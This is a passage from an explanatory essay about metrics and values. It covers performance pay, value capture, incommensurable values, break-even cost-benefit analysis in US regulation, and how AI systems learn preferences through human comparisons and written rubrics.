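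*Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, provides the best evidence that bonuses can improve learning they don't reward. In a randomised experiment in India, bonuses based on test results raised pupils' scores by 0.19 standard deviations in maths and 0.12 in language. Pupils did better on questions that required understanding as well as on mechanical ones. They also improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus, where the example of the ten hours would lead us to expect a decline. Spending a similar amount on extra resources for other randomly chosen schools helped pupils less.

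Perhaps the Indian pupils learned more science because they could read the textbook more easily, or because their teachers worked harder at everything. In either case, the rewarded and unrewarded subjects were not drawing on a fixed supply of effort. But improvement in the unrewarded subjects does not show that pupils enjoyed school as much as before. Andrabi and Brown also found real gains in learning, and they saw signs of harm only when they asked pupils about school and watched lessons.

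The multitask model also predicted poorly in a recent experiment with government advisers who visit farmers in Pakistan. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026) compared bonuses based on digital records of the advisers' activity with bonuses allocated by supervisors. Meetings became longer under every scheme, although advisers paid to hold more meetings might have been expected to rush them. However, length is only a proxy for quality, and the advisers paid by activity mainly made repeat visits to the same farmers. Supervisors showed less favouritism when somebody checked how they allocated the bonuses, and marginalised farmers then benefited more.

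Bonuses can also affect who does the job, which the example of one teacher leaves out. *Attracting and Retaining Highly Effective Educators in Hard-to-Staff Schools* (Morgan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines a programme that offered highly effective teachers substantial performance-based pay to work in a district's lowest-achieving schools. Achievement there rose almost to the district average. When the programme ended in some of the schools, effective teachers left at high rates and achievement fell immediately. In the Pakistani private schools, too, the estimated effect of performance pay on test scores doubles when the better teachers it attracted are counted.

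None of these experiments produced a collapse like the one in the worked example. Whether a bonus damages an unrewarded good seems to depend on whether that good competes with the rewarded one. A factory worker who hurries has less time to be careful, but a child who learns to read can use that skill in every lesson. Visits to dying patients look more like the factory work, because a nurse with two hours cannot make more visits without making them shorter. A hospice that paid her by the visit would have reason to worry that she would spend less time with the frightened man.

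### When people adopt the metric as their own goal

People can also let a metric guide them when nobody pays them to. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

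Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone whose values are rich or not yet fully formed encounters a simplified version of them and, without adapting it, lets it dominate their decisions in some part of life. The simplified version is often a number that an institution produces. Value capture can happen to groups as well as individuals, and people may agree to it willingly.

Value capture differs from gaming, where someone pursues a metric without believing in it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. She presumably did not think this was good teaching. If the school had stopped rating teachers by test results, she would have had no reason to do it again. A captured teacher would sincerely believe that good teaching means higher scores, and would keep pursuing them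 after the ratings stopped.

Nguyen illustrates the difference with research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on rankings of American law schools. Before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* published its rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities nearby. Students learned about these missions by reading, visiting and talking to people, and had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to become. Afterwards, schools that put effort into things the rankings didn't measure tended to fall in the rankings and so lose applicants and donations. Most schools gave up their missions. Administrators may have done so reluctantly, without changing their minds about what mattered, but many students seemed to want the highest-ranked school just because it ranked highest.

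A person can also use a metric without gaming it or being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel better in her body might aim for 8,000 steps a day, then ask herself after a few months whether she feels better. If her knees hurt, she can try swimming. She uses the step count only as a tool and still judges her progress by her fuller idea of health.

Capture can be hard to notice because people may go on describing their values as they always did. Nguyen calls this application capture. A hospice manager might sincerely say she cares about patients' comfort but judge each day by the number of visits. If she never asks whether the patients were comfortable, the number of visits has in practice replaced comfort as the value she acts on.

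The evidence for value capture is weaker than the evidence about bonuses. Students' online posts make it hard to tell whether they care about a ranking for its own sake or because employers do. Nguyen also cites the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its creators warned that it was grossly oversimplified, yet governments became determined to rise in it even though doing so brought no concrete reward. But a better reputation is a kind of reward, and a minister can want one without believing that the index captures what makes a country good to live in.

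### Why numbers attract

Nguyen suggests that people adopt metrics as values partly because they tend to believe what they can easily take in. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept a claim in a clear typeface, and numbers are familiar to everyone. McNamara is said to have been impressed in this way in 1965, when he interrupted a Marine colonel's briefing to restate it in figures. The colonel began giving everything in numbers and percentages, so blatantly that a reporter started laughing and had to leave the tent. McNamara later called the colonel one of the finest officers he had ever met.

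Metrics also make it easier for people to justify themselves. A woman may struggle to explain why a particular walk restored her spirits, but anybody can understand that she walked 12,000 steps. If everyone around her uses the same measure, they can compare their achievements without having to explain what they care about, which saves a lot of effort. People who choose the chocolate cockroach because it is worth more may also be looking for a choice that is easy to justify.

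Nguyen adds that simple goals are pleasant. Game players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing, whereas in ordinary life it is often unclear what counts as success. A metric can bring some of that clarity to exercise or work.

### The cost of a ready-made value

Nguyen accepts that people learn most of their values from parents, friends and the society around them, but he argues that values work best when people adjust them to their own circumstances. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard grades of difficulty, as most beginners do. His exhaustion and dread showed him that this goal did not suit him, so he began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home happy and rested. Someone who treats the grades as the whole point of climbing cannot use such feelings to revise the goal.

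Institutions cannot easily offer measures that people can adjust. The historian Theodore Porter, whom Nguyen discusses, gives the example of the hide, an old English unit of land that meant roughly enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so people could learn from the number of hides roughly how many families the land could support, which was what they most needed to know. But only someone with local knowledge could say how large a hide should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant government can record acres, add them up and compare them, although ten acres might feed one family well and leave another hungry.

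A federal agency that compares hospices across the country needs a standard unit, like the acre. It cannot publish a measure that means "as much company as each patient wanted", because every hospice would interpret it differently. If Nguyen is right, the features that make a count of visits useful to the agency also make it a bad definition of good care for a nurse to adopt.

Designing the measure themselves would only partly help the nurses. Nguyen tells a slightly fictionalised story about a campaign he joined to protect the humanities at his university. The members decided to push for more staff and a more diverse staff because they could track progress towards both. Nguyen would also have liked to promote creativity, but the group had no way to measure it across departments and over several years. He calls it value swamping when people choose their own targets but leave out whatever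 they cannot express in a widely understood form.

### When a simple goal helps

The obvious objection is that many people want their values to be captured by a metric. Someone who has meant to exercise for ten years may buy a Fitbit because a vague wish to be healthier has never got him to do it. If counting steps gets him to exercise, it has helped him live by his own values. Nguyen accepts this, and says he aims to make the drawbacks visible, since the benefits are usually obvious.

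His case for adjusting one's own values also assumes that people read their experience correctly. Dread may mean that a goal is wrong for someone, or that the goal is hard. A nurse who is upset by sitting with dying patients could gradually persuade herself that good nursing is mostly careful paperwork, and she might feel much happier. A visit count that she did not choose and cannot adjust would at least show that she had stopped going into the rooms. Similarly, a student whose family knows no lawyers may learn more from a crude ranking than from a campus tour, whatever the ranking leaves out.

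Some purposes also require many people to pursue the same target. Nguyen's examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where it would be hopeless for everyone to define success for themselves. He compares the choice of when to use a shared target to federalism, in which a national government makes some laws and towns make others. Large organisations can have standard measures, provided people do not let them determine decisions better made by individuals or small groups.

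In the hospice, this might mean the manager reports the visit count to the agency and investigates when it falls, but does not use it to judge whether a nurse spent her afternoon well. She could ask the nurse what happened, look in on some patients herself, and see whether those visited most also seem most at ease. If they often don't, she has learned that the count may be a poor measure of care, as well as something about the nurse's work.

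## How can a decision weigh what has no agreed price?

A manager who doesn't simply follow the visit count still has to fill in the rota. She must weigh the frightened man's need for company against the chance that another patient has pain the nurse could treat. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare such things at all. Governments face the same problem with far more money at stake, and they have developed several ways to decide anyway.

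### No common unit, or no comparison

Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says that incommensurable values "lack a common measure." Incomparability is a stronger condition. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them.

Options can be compared even when they are incommensurable, in the sense that no single unit measures both. Sparing one patient a night of agony, for example, is plainly better than giving another a minute's chat, though pain relief and company share no unit. Philosophers do not use the term consistently, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options incommensurable only if neither is better and they are not equally good.

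### Two careers and a pay rise

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, so perhaps they are exactly as good as each other. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year is better than the same career without it.
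3. The legal career with the extra £500 is not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good.

If the two lives had been equally good, the extra £500 would have decided the choice. But most people torn between two such lives would still be torn after a small pay rise.

One reply is that the chooser lacks information. If she knew how each life would go, she might see that one was slightly better. This explanation is hard to rule out for careers, but it is less convincing for Derek Parfit's example of a literary prize. The judges can read everything the poet and the novelist have written and may still find that a slightly better poet would not clearly beat the novelist.

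Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. There are good reasons for each, and no fact about which reasons are stronger.

Chang thinks that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very uncreative one, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart was clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small step along the line cannot change whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Each step seems sound, but the same is true of the argument that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald, and that argument's conclusion is false.

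John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, in which it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but other philosophers have found counterexamples to the principle he relied on. His view still has the advantage of using only vagueness, which everyone already accepts is a feature of many ordinary words.

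These readings have different implications for choice. Raz holds that the person may choose either career, because neither is worse. Chang holds that no choice between truly incomparable options could be justified, but that someone whose options are on a par can give herself a new reason to stick with one by committing to it. On Broome's view, it may be indeterminate which career the person should choose.

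Freedom to choose either option can also leave a person worse off. Someone could leave music for a slightly worse legal career, then leave that for a slightly worse musical one, and end up with less than she started with although no single move looked wrong. Broome replies that in choosing law over music she has also chosen it over any worse musical career, and that she should stick to this unless she is prepared to disown her earlier choice. A hospice likewise has reason to settle on a policy instead of reopening the question repeatedly.

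### Why no unit does not mean no weight

The manager cannot count company as zero under any of these readings. If a musical life counted for nothing, a good legal career would be better at any salary, and nobody would have reason to feel torn. Larger changes also make a difference. If the legal career paid £1 million more a year, or the clarinettist could find work only one night a month, many people would know which to choose.

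Raz can explain this because he thinks there are real reasons on both sides, and Chang can because she thinks the options are comparable. On Broome's view, it is unclear which career is better only because both have considerable merit. Keeping a patient company also doesn't have unlimited weight just because its value has no unit. If the other three patients were in severe pain that only the nurse could treat, she should go to them.

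### Does every choice imply a price?

An economist may object that the manager sets a price whatever she thinks about incommensurability. If the nurse's time costs $50 an hour and the manager gives the man two hours of it, she has treated his comfort as worth at least $100. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, makes the same point about governments in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argues that officials who pursue a goal will spend a specific amount on it, whether or not they admit to making a trade-off.

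Leaving prices unstated can also be wasteful. Suppose one agency spends $20 million for each life it saves, while another rejects a measure that would save lives for $1 million each. Officials who refuse to calculate these figures will not notice that moving the money from the first agency to the rejected measure would save 20 people for every one it saves now.

This is a good reason to work out what decisions cost, but a choice does not fully show how much someone values the options. The manager's decision does not show whether she would also have spent $150 or $5,000. If careers in music and law are on a par, someone who chooses music could just as reasonably have chosen law, so the choice does not show that music was worth more to them.

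In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson objects to putting all goods on a single scale. She argues that people value goods in different ways, not only in different amounts. They love their friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use saucepans. It would be a mistake to value a friend as a useful object, however highly. Anderson also holds that if comparing the overall worth of two goods would serve no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is worth more. In one example, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, rather than which is worth more.

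Raz made a related point about someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thought this was because refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objected that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

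Chang also replies to Anderson that people sometimes have to compare goods they usually have no reason to compare. The hospice manager faces such a case. She owes care to all four patients, so she cannot decide where to send the nurse by asking what she owes to each.

Sunstein accepts part of Anderson's view. He agrees that a man planning a last holiday with his dying wife would be thinking about her in the wrong way if he explicitly calculated how much the trip was worth. But he defends putting money values on goods in public policy as a way of making trade-offs, not as a description of what the goods are. That seems right, as long as officials remember the difference. Suppose people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. Sunstein points out that it would make no sense for the government to provide access and then charge them for it, because the purpose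 of the law is to protect them from discrimination.

### Asking people what they would pay

American agencies usually price a benefit by estimating people's willingness to pay for it. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one death on average. Agencies call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small risks, and it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $9 million. Economists often infer it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, although Sunstein notes that workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are.

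Nobody buys or sells the sound of a familiar church bell, so researchers who want to price it have to ask people what they would pay to keep it. Suppose they ask ten residents. Seven say $20, one says $0 because he doesn't care, and two write that it is not for sale, which economists call a protest answer. The average is $14 if the researchers count the protest answers as zero and $17.50 if they leave them out, but neither figure reflects the views of the two people who may care most.

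Other answers are hard to interpret as prices. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People were apparently expressing concern about birds in general.

Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford. A poor woman who offers $50 may need the benefit far more than a rich man who offers $1,000. Sunstein accepts that wheelchair access could add more to people's welfare than it takes from those who pay for it, even if the total people would be willing to pay is less than it costs.

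In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) propose extending the method to moral concerns. If people would pay to protect animals or foreigners, they lose something when the government fails to protect them, and agencies should count that loss. Posner and Sunstein accept that this loss is not the main reason to protect anyone. The difficulty is clearest with animals, which cannot answer a survey about what protection is worth to them. If the public lost interest in farm animals, this part of the benefit of protecting them would shrink, even though the animals would suffer as much as before.

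### Minimums and ranges

The hospice could avoid prices by setting a minimum standard. It might require that no patient in severe pain waits more than half an hour for a nurse, and let her spend the rest of her time keeping people company. This works well when she can meet the standard for everyone. If two patients need her at once and she can reach only one in time, she cannot use the rule to choose between them. A minimum also gives no credit for exceeding it, just as CMS awards the same point however far a hospice's nursing minutes are above the tenth percentile. And choosing a limit of half an hour rather than ten minutes again requires someone to weigh pain against company.

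Another method is to try a range of weights and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the plan with four short visits would prevent three more hours of pain, while the other plan would give a patient an hour and a half more of the company he or she badly wants. The other plan is better only if an hour of company is worth more than two hours of pain relief. If the manager and her staff disagree about the weight but all put it between half an hour and an hour and a half of pain relief, they can agree on the short visits. If their estimates run from one hour to four, they can see what they disagree about, but the method doesn't settle it.

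In 2010, according to Sunstein, American officials put the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $6 and $66, with a central value of about $23. A measure that avoided a tonne for $5 would be worth its cost at every figure in that range, and one that cost $70 would not be worth it at any. At $30, the answer depends on which figure they use. Narrowing the range would give more definite answers, but without better evidence it would only hide the uncertainty.

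### Working back from the cost

Break-even analysis starts with what a decision costs and asks how much its unpriced benefits would have to be worth to justify it:

value needed per harm prevented = (cost − quantified benefits) ÷ number of harms prevented

Sunstein describes how the US Department of Justice used this method for a rule about space for wheelchairs in public toilets. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the costs exceeded the quantified benefits by about $32.6 million a year. The department expected disabled people to use the improved rooms 677 million times a year, so the shortfall was just under 5 cents per use. The rule was justified if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were worth at least that much per use. Rooms with doors that open inwards were rarer and more expensive to alter, and their shortfall was $19.14 million for 8.7 million uses, or $2.20 per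 use.

Hardly anyone would say that avoiding humiliation is worth less than 5 cents. Most people would probably also say it is worth at least $2.20. The calculation gives them an amount to judge, but it cannot show that their judgment is right.

Breakeven analysis is less helpful when nobody knows how many harms a rule will prevent. If a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and a regulation costs $5 billion, the regulation has to reduce the chance of a crisis by at least half a percentage point to justify its cost. Officials may have no idea whether it will. Sunstein suggests looking for a lower or upper limit on the benefits, or comparing them with something that already has a price. For example, the value of a statistical life may serve as a ceiling for many harms short of death.

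Officials can also skip the calculation. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars. The rule's cost was $546 million to $620 million, and its quantified benefits were $265 million to $396 million. The department justified the difference partly by citing the anguish of parents who run over their own children. That is a serious reason, but the department did no formal break-even analysis, so readers could not easily judge whether it was enough to make up the difference.

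### The prison rape rule

In 2012 the Department of Justice issued national standards for preventing rape and other sexual abuse in prisons, jails, police cells and youth facilities. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put the cost of full compliance at $468.5 million a year. Since there are no other quantified benefits to subtract from that cost, the formula gives the value that sparing each victim must have for the standards to justify their cost.

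| Victims spared each year | Value needed per victim |
|---|---|
| 500 | $937,000 |
| 1,671 | about $280,000 |
| 5,000 | $93,700 |
| 10,000 | $46,850 |

The department worked in the opposite direction, first putting a value on sparing a victim and then calculating that the standards had to spare 1,671 victims for their benefits to match their cost. That was fewer than one in a hundred of the more than 209,400 people it estimated had been victims in prisons, jails and youth facilities in 2008.

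The department valued the most serious abuse of an adult at $310,000 based on what society would pay to prevent it, or at $480,000 based on what a victim might accept as compensation. The second figure relied heavily on jury awards for pain and suffering. The figure for a young person in a youth facility was $675,000. The least serious kinds of unwanted touching of adults came to $600. To reach that figure, the department took an earlier estimate of $270 for comparable assaults outside prison, doubled it because a prisoner cannot get away from the abuser, and adjusted for inflation. It judged, rather than measured, how much worse it is to be trapped.

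Because the values differ so much, the kinds of abuse that the standards prevent matter as much as the number of victims. If the standards prevented only the most serious abuse of adults, valued at $480,000 per victim, they would break even by sparing about 976 people. If they prevented only the kind valued at $600, they would have to spare about 781,000, several times the total number of victims. The department assumed that all kinds of abuse would fall by the same proportion.

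The department also tried six combinations of methods for counting victims and valuing the harm, which gave break-even points between 1,667 and 2,329. That range is fairly narrow for such uncertain values, which makes the conclusion more credible. The analysis is weaker on whether the standards would work. One state agency said that no data could predict how effective they would be. The department conceded that this might be true but replied that nobody had shown such a modest reduction to be implausible.

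### How dignity entered the decision

The department did not put a price on dignity. It wrote that constitutional rights express the country's "deepest commitments to human dignity and equality", and that among the benefits it had not priced, "these values stand paramount." The other benefits it left unpriced included less fear among prisoners who are never attacked and less worry for their families. It argued that all of these benefits lowered the number of victims the rule had to spare to justify its cost, but did not say by how much.

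Dignity therefore strengthened a case that the department already thought was sufficient. It could have mattered more in deciding how strict the standards should be. A policy group told the department that it had undervalued the unquantified benefits and that a better analysis would support stricter rules. The department replied that it was unclear how it could have underestimated benefits whose value nobody could estimate. That is a poor answer, because leaving a benefit out of a total in effect counts it as zero, which can be too low.

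Congress had also forbidden standards that imposed "substantial additional costs" on prisons, but it did not define "substantial". The department calculated that the cost was 0.6% of the $79.5 billion the country spent in a year on prisons and similar institutions, and concluded that this was not substantial. Some prison agencies had wanted the department to consider whether they could afford the standards.

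The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objected to pricing rape. It argued that cost-benefit analysis presumes consent, which a rape victim has not given, and that the rule would have been the same without the analysis. The lack of consent is a good reason not to treat $480,000 as a price at which rape becomes acceptable, but the department used the figure to decide how much to spend on prevention. It also had to answer critics, including a state prison agency that had claimed the costs far outweighed the benefits of a modest reduction in abuse. The analysis let the public check that claim.

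Sunstein sees break-even analysis as a way to take dignity seriously without pretending to know its price. *Virtue Analysis*, a published reply, calls his proposals an important step towards reconciling values such as dignity with rational administration. The method makes officials state their assumptions, but it can't determine how much dignity should count when the threshold is high enough for reasonable people to disagree.

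### What American agencies must do

President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (2011) directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible. It also allows, but does not require, them to consider things that are difficult or impossible to quantify, such as fairness, human dignity and who gains or loses from a rule. Sunstein notes that the reference to human dignity was new.

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, gives more detailed instructions. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023. One change allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer people. In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version. That order left Executive Order 13563 in place.

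Break-even analysis is still part of the guidance after the return to the 2003 circular. Under that version, the option with the largest net benefit in dollars is not necessarily the best one. If unquantified benefits are likely to be important, agencies following it should work out how small those benefits could be before the rule would no longer be worthwhile.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since reduced the number of benefits it prices. For decades it had put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. It announced that it would stop in an analysis released on 12 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The analysis accompanied a rule on gas turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering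 Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change was to apply to every proposal from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

The EPA justified the change by saying that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios that not pricing a health effect is different from not considering or valuing it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). The agency presented the change as temporary, saying it would keep quantifying emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the effects again (Carrier Management, 2026).

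The spokesperson is right that a benefit can count without a price. But emissions are measured in tonnes, and an official cannot tell from the tonnage of soot alone how many people it will make ill. If the costs of a rule appear in dollars and its benefits only in tonnes, she may easily start to disregard the benefits, as in the McNamara fallacy. The agency also criticised its past estimates for lacking ranges or other qualifications, but it could have fixed that by adding them.

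A wide range of estimates is sometimes enough for a decision. Suppose a pollution limit would cost $90 million a year and, for simplicity, the EPA values each death avoided at $9 million. The limit breaks even if it prevents ten deaths a year. If the agency's scientists think it would prevent between 20 and 200, the limit is worth the cost even on the lowest estimate. If they think the number is between 2 and 200, the agency has to decide how much risk of wasting money it will accept to avoid a risk of letting people die.

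## Can an AI system learn values that people cannot state?

An official who cannot price a benefit can still describe it and let readers decide how much it matters. A programmer training an AI system needs more than a description, because the usual methods require a score for whatever the system does. For many goals, nobody knows how to write a rule that gives the right score, although almost anyone would recognise a good result. Researchers therefore looked for ways to infer the score from people's choices.

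### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. To write a scoring rule for backflips, they would have had to decide how much height, rotation and a clean landing each count. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. OpenAI, where some of the team worked, reported that writing a scoring rule by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The person choosing did not have to say what makes a backflip good and could rely, like Polanyi's cyclist, on knowledge she had never put into words.

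Developers later applied the method to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. Train a language model on text.
2. Have it write two answers to the same request, and ask a person which is better. Repeat this many times.
3. Train a reward model, a program that scores answers, until its scores fit the choices people made.
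4. Adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Suppose a man types, "My brother died this morning." Reply A offers sympathy and asks what his brother was like. Reply B offers sympathy and lists what to do about the death certificate and the funeral. To turn people's choices between A and B into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

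chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and e is about 2.718. The formula is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A's score is 3 and B's is 2, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. So if 73 of 100 people choose A, the training pushes the two scores towards a difference of 1. Only differences between scores matter, so a reply that scores 4 is not twice as good as one that scores 2, just as 4°C is not twice as hot as 2°C.

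### The return of written criteria

Developers also train AI systems on stated criteria. If the task is to write a program, they can run the program and reward the system when it passes a set of tests. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, also included automatic checks of format and length. For tasks without such tests, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade each answer. A rubric for the reply to the grieving man might include "expresses sympathy" and "does not rush him". Some developers write a constitution, a set of general principles, and have a language model use it to choose between answers in place of a human rater.

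It is unclear how much companies rely on each method. Spangher and colleagues write that developers now improve models mainly through constitutions, rubrics and automatic checks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that most companies still depend heavily on human comparisons, and that companies disclose little about the process. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can use automatic checks for code and human comparisons for conversation.

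Written criteria have advantages. A rater can compare two condolence messages in a minute, but comparing two large pieces of software could take days, so human comparisons become very expensive as tasks get longer. Outsiders can also read a rubric and object to it, which they cannot do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model. But whoever applies a rubric still has to interpret it, and that draws on some unstated knowledge. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not. A language model that grades whether a reply "does not rush him" likewise depends on what it has picked up from human writing about grief.

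### How much the criteria miss

The October 2026 study by Spangher and colleagues estimates how much of people's preferences is missed by written criteria. Its 317 million judgements come from decisions people had already made for their own purposes, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke. Most are vote and engagement totals, and about 16 million are individually recorded. The researchers turned the data into 42 prediction tasks and based their main estimates on 28 of them.

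To find criteria, they showed language models examples of favoured and unfavoured texts and asked what distinguished them. They also drew on a collection of about 53,000 criteria, many from professional guidance and community rules. They then tried to implement each criterion both as a computer program and as an instruction to a language model. For stories, one program measured paragraph structure and how the density of verbs rose, as a rough sign of a plot building. One of the written criteria was that the sentences could be read aloud without stumbling. They trained the full model, a fairly small language model, on the texts and the verdicts on them, usually with the criteria scores added.

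The researchers measured each method by how often it gave a favoured text a higher score than an unfavoured one. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. For stories on a Reddit forum where readers vote, programs achieved 0.609, programs and written criteria together achieved 0.665, and the full model achieved 0.792. The articulated share is the part of the full model's success, beyond guessing, that the criteria can match:

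(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 ÷ 0.292 ≈ 57%

The criteria therefore captured about 57% of what the full model could predict and missed about 43%. The 57% is not a share of everything readers liked, because the full model itself put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

The table gives one task from each field. All use crowd responses except the one in law, where a government agency decided which public comments to answer.

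| Field | Outcome | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Votes for answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Law and policy | Agency answered a comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Journalism | BBC most-read stories | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Humour | Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
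| Research | Citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Fiction | Votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Stated criteria capture most of what can be predicted about people's preferences in most fields. Automatic checks do less well, even in mathematics, where programs that checked whether an answer was correct hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept (0.55 at best). Stated criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and skipped no steps, did better, at about 0.65.

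Two people also read texts that the full model had scored highly and the criteria had not, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name some of what the criteria had missed, but found it hard to describe in more detail. For example, a grader whose rubric included the word "surprising" would still have to judge which endings will surprise a reader.

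### Missing criteria and misleading cues

The obvious objection is that a longer list of criteria would have closed the gap. Spangher and colleagues tested this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. If most of the animals in the latest catch already carry a tag, few are left to find. Similarly, if most of the criteria in the latest round of proposals have come up before, few are probably missing. The estimated limit on what further criteria could add is

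G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the last round and μ is the proportion of its proposals that were new. If the last round raised the score by 0.006 and a third of its proposals were new, further searching should add no more than about 0.003. The formula assumes that people and programs tend to find the most useful criteria first.

For the Reddit stories, the score rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144 and was levelling off at about 0.668, so more criteria of the same kind would hardly have helped. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The method allows a further gain of 0.13 for press releases that news outlets picked up, where the gap is only 0.025, and 0.065 for the BBC stories, where the gap is 0.045. According to the paper's main text, missing criteria have minimal effects in every task, but five tasks, including these two and citations, are marked in the appendix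 as ones where more searching could still narrow the gap.

The full model might also have an unfair advantage if it relies on cues unrelated to quality, such as signs of when somebody posted a story. The researchers searched for such cues and removed or adjusted for them. To test the search, they planted false cues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of favoured jokes and 15% of the others, and the search found all of them. In their strictest correction, they subtracted everything in the full model's score that varied with a suspect cue. The full model then stayed ahead of the criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks.

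The paper describes the other ten results as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it has room to develop, and correcting for length would remove that too. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether those ten gaps are real or come from misleading cues. They include the gap for acceptance at a major AI conference, although peer review is one of the fields where the paper reports the largest gaps. Fiction and citations passed the strict test. For the Reddit stories, the correction lowered the full model's score to 0.738, which would raise the articulated share from 57% to about 69%.

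Better graders would not close the gap of 0.127 for stories either. Improving the instructions for each criterion added at most 0.05 in any task, and using a better language model to apply them added at most about 0.03.

Some of what looked impossible to state was disagreement between groups. In one test, the researchers predicted which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit communities for long-form writing and discussion. With a single model for all four communities, the criteria scored 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When each community had its own model using the same criteria, the scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. The moderators' standards could mostly be put into words, but each community weighed them differently. In eight other tasks, including the Reddit stories, separate models did not close the gap between the criteria and the full model.

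For citations, the criteria lacked context. Adding information about how similar papers had fared closed nearly half the gap. A paper's citations depend partly on what else its field is publishing, which someone who reads only that paper cannot know, however well they can describe the paper.

### More judges, or a different kind of judgement

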